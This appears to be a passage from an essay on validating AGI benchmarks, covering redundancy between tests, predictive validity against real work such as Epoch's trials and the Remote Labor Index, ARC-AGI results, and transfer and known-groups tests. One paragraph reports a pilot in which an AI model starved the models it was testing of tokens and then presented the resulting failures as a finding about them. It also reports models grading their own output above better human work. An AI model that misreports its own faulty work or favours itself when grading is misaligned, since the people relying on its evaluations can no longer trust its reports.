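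A high rank correlation can still hide the differences that matter most for an AGI benchmark. If a new test reverses the order of the top four among 20 models and leaves the other 16 in place, its rank correlation with the old test is above 0.98. A designer who wants to compare frontier models should therefore check whether the new test is redundant for those models, as well as for the whole field.

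Redundant tests also distort average scores. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) examined 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as judging depth and pointing to objects. They collected published scores for 51 models and ran tests to fill in 159 missing scores. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Merging each pair into a single score moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places because it was relatively weak at pointing, which the original average had counted twice.

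They also looked for a smaller set of benchmarks, adding one at a time according to

utility = spread of scores × (1 − share of variance that the chosen benchmarks already explain)

Four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the total utility of all 12, but not necessarily the same share of the information. The measure of spread, the Gini coefficient, divides by the mean score, so it favours hard benchmarks, as the Discriminability Score does. Noise is also hard to predict from other benchmarks, so an unreliable test can appear to contribute unique information. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that only repeated testing can distinguish noise from unique information.

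### When agreement is good evidence

Li and colleagues treat agreement with earlier tests as a weakness in a benchmark, while Qian and colleagues treat consistency with the rankings of similar benchmarks as a strength. These positions are compatible, because agreement can help to show what a test measures and can also show that the test adds no new information to the others.

It also matters where the agreement comes from. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine benchmarks that do not test spatial skills, then removed its effect from the 12 physical benchmarks. The average correlation between these fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but some pairs changed much less than others:

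| Pair of benchmarks | Original correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench both test whether a model can point to a place in an image. Their scores still correlate closely after the adjustment, which is good evidence that they measure a specific skill and a good reason to count them as one test in an average. ERQA, which tests reasoning about a robot's surroundings, had a correlation of 0.73 with EmbSpatial before the adjustment, mainly because generally capable models do well on both. That correlation is therefore poor evidence that they measure the same spatial skill.

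A redundant test can still be useful in reserve, as a check on the other. If two tests have always agreed and a new model does far better on one than on the other, that test's items may have leaked, or the developer may have trained the model on similar ones.

The designer of an AGI benchmark can't simply remove general ability from the scores, because the benchmark is supposed to measure it. Its scores should correlate to some extent with scores on tests of many different abilities, including tests that share neither its format nor its subject matter. An almost perfect correlation with the average of existing tests would make the benchmark redundant, and could reflect the models' size or release date rather than general ability.

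A designer who thinks existing tests neglect some part of general intelligence should say in advance how the new test's rankings will differ from theirs. If the missing part is learning, the new rankings should resemble those from other tests of learning and should place systems like Oak low, because they know a great deal but do not improve with practice. If the results match the prediction, the difference from older tests is evidence of validity. If the rankings differ in ways that nobody predicted and that change when the designer repeats the test, the likely explanation is noise.

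## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

A benchmark has predictive validity if a difference between two models' scores predicts a difference in their performance on tasks that the benchmark's designers did not choose. Agreement with other benchmarks is weaker evidence, because benchmarks tend to share faults. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Benchmarks with these faults can agree with each other and still predict poorly how a model would do in a job.

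### A fair forecast

Psychologists call a measure of performance outside the test a criterion. For a test of learning, it might be the quality of a model's work after a month at an unfamiliar company. People other than the test's designers should choose the criterion's tasks and grade the results, without knowing the models' test scores. The tasks should also look different from the test items, because otherwise a model could prepare for both with the same practice.

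Real work is hard to sample too. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes one task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The model must write a price quotation for a prospective customer of a medical equipment company, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that it must find online. Success is good evidence that the model can write quotations, but weak evidence that it could look after the customer for a year.

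The forecaster should record the prediction before anyone knows the outcome. If a researcher has scores on 20 independent benchmarks, none of them related to the job, the chance that at least one will appear to predict performance in the job at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking that benchmark afterwards would mistake a coincidence for a prediction. The record should name the models, the harness, the criterion and the grading method, because any of these can change the result. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable beats another model by 66.1% to 61.2% when graded against a rubric (a list of requirements), but trails it by 1785 to 1800 in Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons.

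A useful forecast also has to be more accurate than one based on release date alone. Newer models do better at almost everything, so release date is enough to predict that next year's best model will outperform this year's. It is much harder to predict which of two models released in the same month will do better, or by how much.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a simple way to record forecasts. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, picked some regular work tasks, gave them to AI agents, and wrote down the probability that AI would manage each one by a given date. The agents failed all of them at the time. One can score such forecasts with the Brier score:

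Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A benchmark adds no predictive value if forecasts based on it score no better than forecasts based on release dates.

### Two models that tied on the index

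Epoch AI later expanded Ho's experiment, providing a recent check on its own Capabilities Index. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against the standard it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

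Hong reported a second round in November, again with six models. These are the leaders in each round:

| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Share of the standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

The November models scored about the same on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work. If the two rounds were equally hard, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index and none on Epoch's work, while Anthropic's gained eight on the index and 17 on Epoch's work. No model met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

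A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision on every task, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

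The study is small. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across 11 tasks, the number used in October, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and a 17-point lead would be only just significant. The tasks come from one research organisation, and luck can affect the result of a single attempt. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the finding that "no model met the standard on any task" applies only to the remaining tasks.

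Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested a different selection of work and got a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Both results are compatible with a tie on the index, because two models can be equally good on average and still suit different jobs. The Epoch study is therefore a strong warning against choosing a model for a job by its index value, but two models are too few to show how well the index predicts performance in general.

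### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients paid for. The projects cover 23 fields, and most come from online freelance platforms. Each includes the client's original brief and a human professional's finished work. An agent works from the brief, and evaluators compare its result with the professional's by hand. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

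When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Scores this low can't confirm or refute a benchmark's ranking of models. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on three projects and Grok 4 on five, a difference that could easily be luck. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

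Better models explain only part of the rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the setup behind Fable 5's result. The agent could operate more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound, and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Nobody has published the older models' results with this setup, so we don't know how much of the rise came from the setup.

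All-or-nothing grading also makes progress look sudden. Suppose a project has ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. An agent that meets 70% of requirements completes 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its projects. At 80% it completes about 11%, and at 90% about 35%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how steady improvement in quality can sharply raise an automation rate. It also shows how a model could meet most of Epoch's requirements without completing a single task.

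### Could anyone have predicted 41%?

One way to find out is to treat the RLI as another benchmark and apply the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for its index. At the RLI's launch, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects, and its value on Epoch's index is 150. Even if a forecaster had known that the best model would reach 174 on the index by November 2026, the forecast would still have depended on the slope of the curve, which can't be estimated from GPT-5's score alone. The slope of WeirdML (0.08) gives a forecast of about 10% of projects completed, while the slope of ARC-AGI (0.21) gives more than 70%. The forecaster could have used the index to predict a large rise, but hardly its size.

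Anthropic reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which also tied on Epoch's index at 169. A curve through the results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra has a slope of 0.14 and predicts 35% for a model at 174 on the index. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher than predicted, which is within the margin of error. More data would have helped, since the curve uses results from only two models.

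That is encouraging for the index, but the fit was made after the fact, with two points and a changing setup. It also assumes that the forecaster knew the index value of 174. According to Epoch AI, the best index value had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Fable 5.2 scored above that trend. A forecaster who extended the trend from GPT-5 would have expected an index value of about 167 and, even with the right slope, an automation rate of under 20%.

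### What the ARC benchmarks predicted

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose over much of the same period. Four models have scores on both tests:

| Model, in order of release | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 41.3% |

ARC-AGI-3 and the test of freelance projects rank the models in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But the models were also released in that order, so release date predicts the ranking equally well. The agreement disappears when models use their developers' own memory features. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 then both score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, although Fable completes twice as many freelance projects.

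These results support ARC Prize's statement that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concludes that it surpassed human efficiency by this measure. The same model failed almost four fifths of the freelance projects. That failure doesn't prove that the model lacks general intelligence, because the projects compared it with a specialist in each of 23 fields, and hardly anyone could match an architect, an animator and a sound engineer at their own work.

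The dates don't support ARC Prize's bolder claim that ARC-AGI-1 showed the arrival of reasoning models before other tests did. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The first of them, o1-preview, scored about 21% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in September 2024, no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. In the same month, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped in December, when OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. But o3 also solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%.

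Years of building larger language models had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o scored about 5%, so the later jump was a clear sign that something other than size had changed. But a high score didn't prove that a system was a reasoning model, since brute-force search had solved 49% of the private puzzles by 2020.

A rival view is that the ARC tests measure one narrow skill, working out the rules of small artificial worlds. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view by giving induction and adaptation little weight in the AGI Score. The success of tiny models trained only on puzzles also supports it. ARC Prize can reply that people use the same skill whenever they meet an unfamiliar machine or start a new job. Rising scores fit both views, because nearly all the models' abilities were improving at the same time. Deciding between them requires an experiment that changes one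 ability and measures what else changes.

### Training on the test and measuring something else

In a transfer test, researchers train two copies of a model, one on tasks like those in the benchmark and the other on the same amount of unrelated material.

Here are invented results for a model called Linden, with 400 items in each test:

| Test | Copy trained on games | Copy trained on history texts | Difference |
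|---|---|---|---|
| New games of the same kind | 70% | 42% | 28 |
| Learning an invented language | 52% | 43% | 9 |
| Learning unfamiliar software | 48% | 41% | 7 |
| Law exam | 61% | 62% | −1 |

The copies began as the same model, so the tester can compare them directly afterwards. Each difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gain in language learning is well beyond the noise, and the gain with software is barely beyond it. These two gains average 8 points, about 29% of the gain on the games. The law exam is a check that the training hasn't just made the model better at taking tests. In this example, most of the improvement is specific to games, but some is a real improvement in learning. If the language and software gains had been close to zero, the practice would have taught the model only games.

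The tester should repeat the experiment with several pairs of copies, because two training runs on the same material can turn out differently.

If practising on a benchmark raises scores without improving performance elsewhere, scores are no longer comparable once some developers have practised. The benchmark may still have been valid before then. Memorising an eye chart doesn't improve anyone's sight, but the chart still works for people who haven't memorised it. Brain-training games are a discouraging precedent for transfer, since players improve at the games but rarely at anything unrelated.

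Full transfer tests are rare for frontier models because few people outside the developers can train them. Outsiders can still compare a model's performance on a familiar task and a less familiar one. Mantell and Stewart report that Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen did this with Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game that models have a lot of information about because it is almost ten years old. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs. In the sequel, which came out in 2026, it won 35%.

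The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, but human results allow a rough correction. Top players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning rise from about 5.7:1 to 19:1, a factor of 3.4. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its runs in the sequel. It won 35%, which suggests that unfamiliarity lowered its win rate only slightly. But the two games have a lot in common, so this is near transfer. Guanghan Ning's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with its predecessor on private puzzle games was a harder test, but outsiders don't know what Opus 5 had practised, and a proper transfer test would control for that.

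### Comparing models with a known difference

A known-groups test compares models that differ in a known way. Their scores should differ on items that need the affected ability and be similar on the rest. The simplest method is to switch one feature of a system on and off.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items that require a model to remember something from the day before and 100 reasoning items that don't. The tester runs an invented model, Walnut, with its long-term memory on and then off. The last three columns show possible results with it off:

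| Items | Memory on | Labels are right | Memory items are faulty | Reasoning items are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80% | 15% | 78% | 15% |
| Reasoning | 70% | 68% | 69% | 30% |

When the labels are right, the memory score falls by 65 points and the reasoning score by only 2. If the memory score hardly changes, Walnut must be able to answer without using its memory, perhaps because the questions reveal the answers. If both scores fall sharply, the reasoning items depend on memory too, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two abilities.

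Kelly and colleagues ran a similar test on Humanity's First Exam by lowering the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon. Its strict score fell far more on mathematical and algorithmic tasks than on vision tasks, which is good evidence that the former require extended reasoning and the vision tasks mostly don't. ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses was less informative because every ARC-AGI-3 game requires exploration, planning and memory together, so there was no group of games on which the score should have stayed the same.

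A tester can also base predictions on differences measured in earlier benchmarks. In September 2026, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was stronger in mathematics than in software engineering. Two months later, Kan and colleagues ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on their professional tasks but described it as bad at software engineering. The weakness showed up again on tasks from a different source. This would be stronger evidence if someone had recorded the prediction in September and both tests had used the same model.

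Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Others could test this by giving Walnut a week of office work with its memory on and another week with it off. If Burnell and colleagues are right, Walnut should do worse in the second week on jobs that depend on earlier instructions, such as following up a client's request from Monday, and about equally well on jobs that come with all the instructions they need. If Walnut does equally well on everything in both weeks, either the work never required long-term memory or something else in the system, such as a folder of old emails, was substituting for it.
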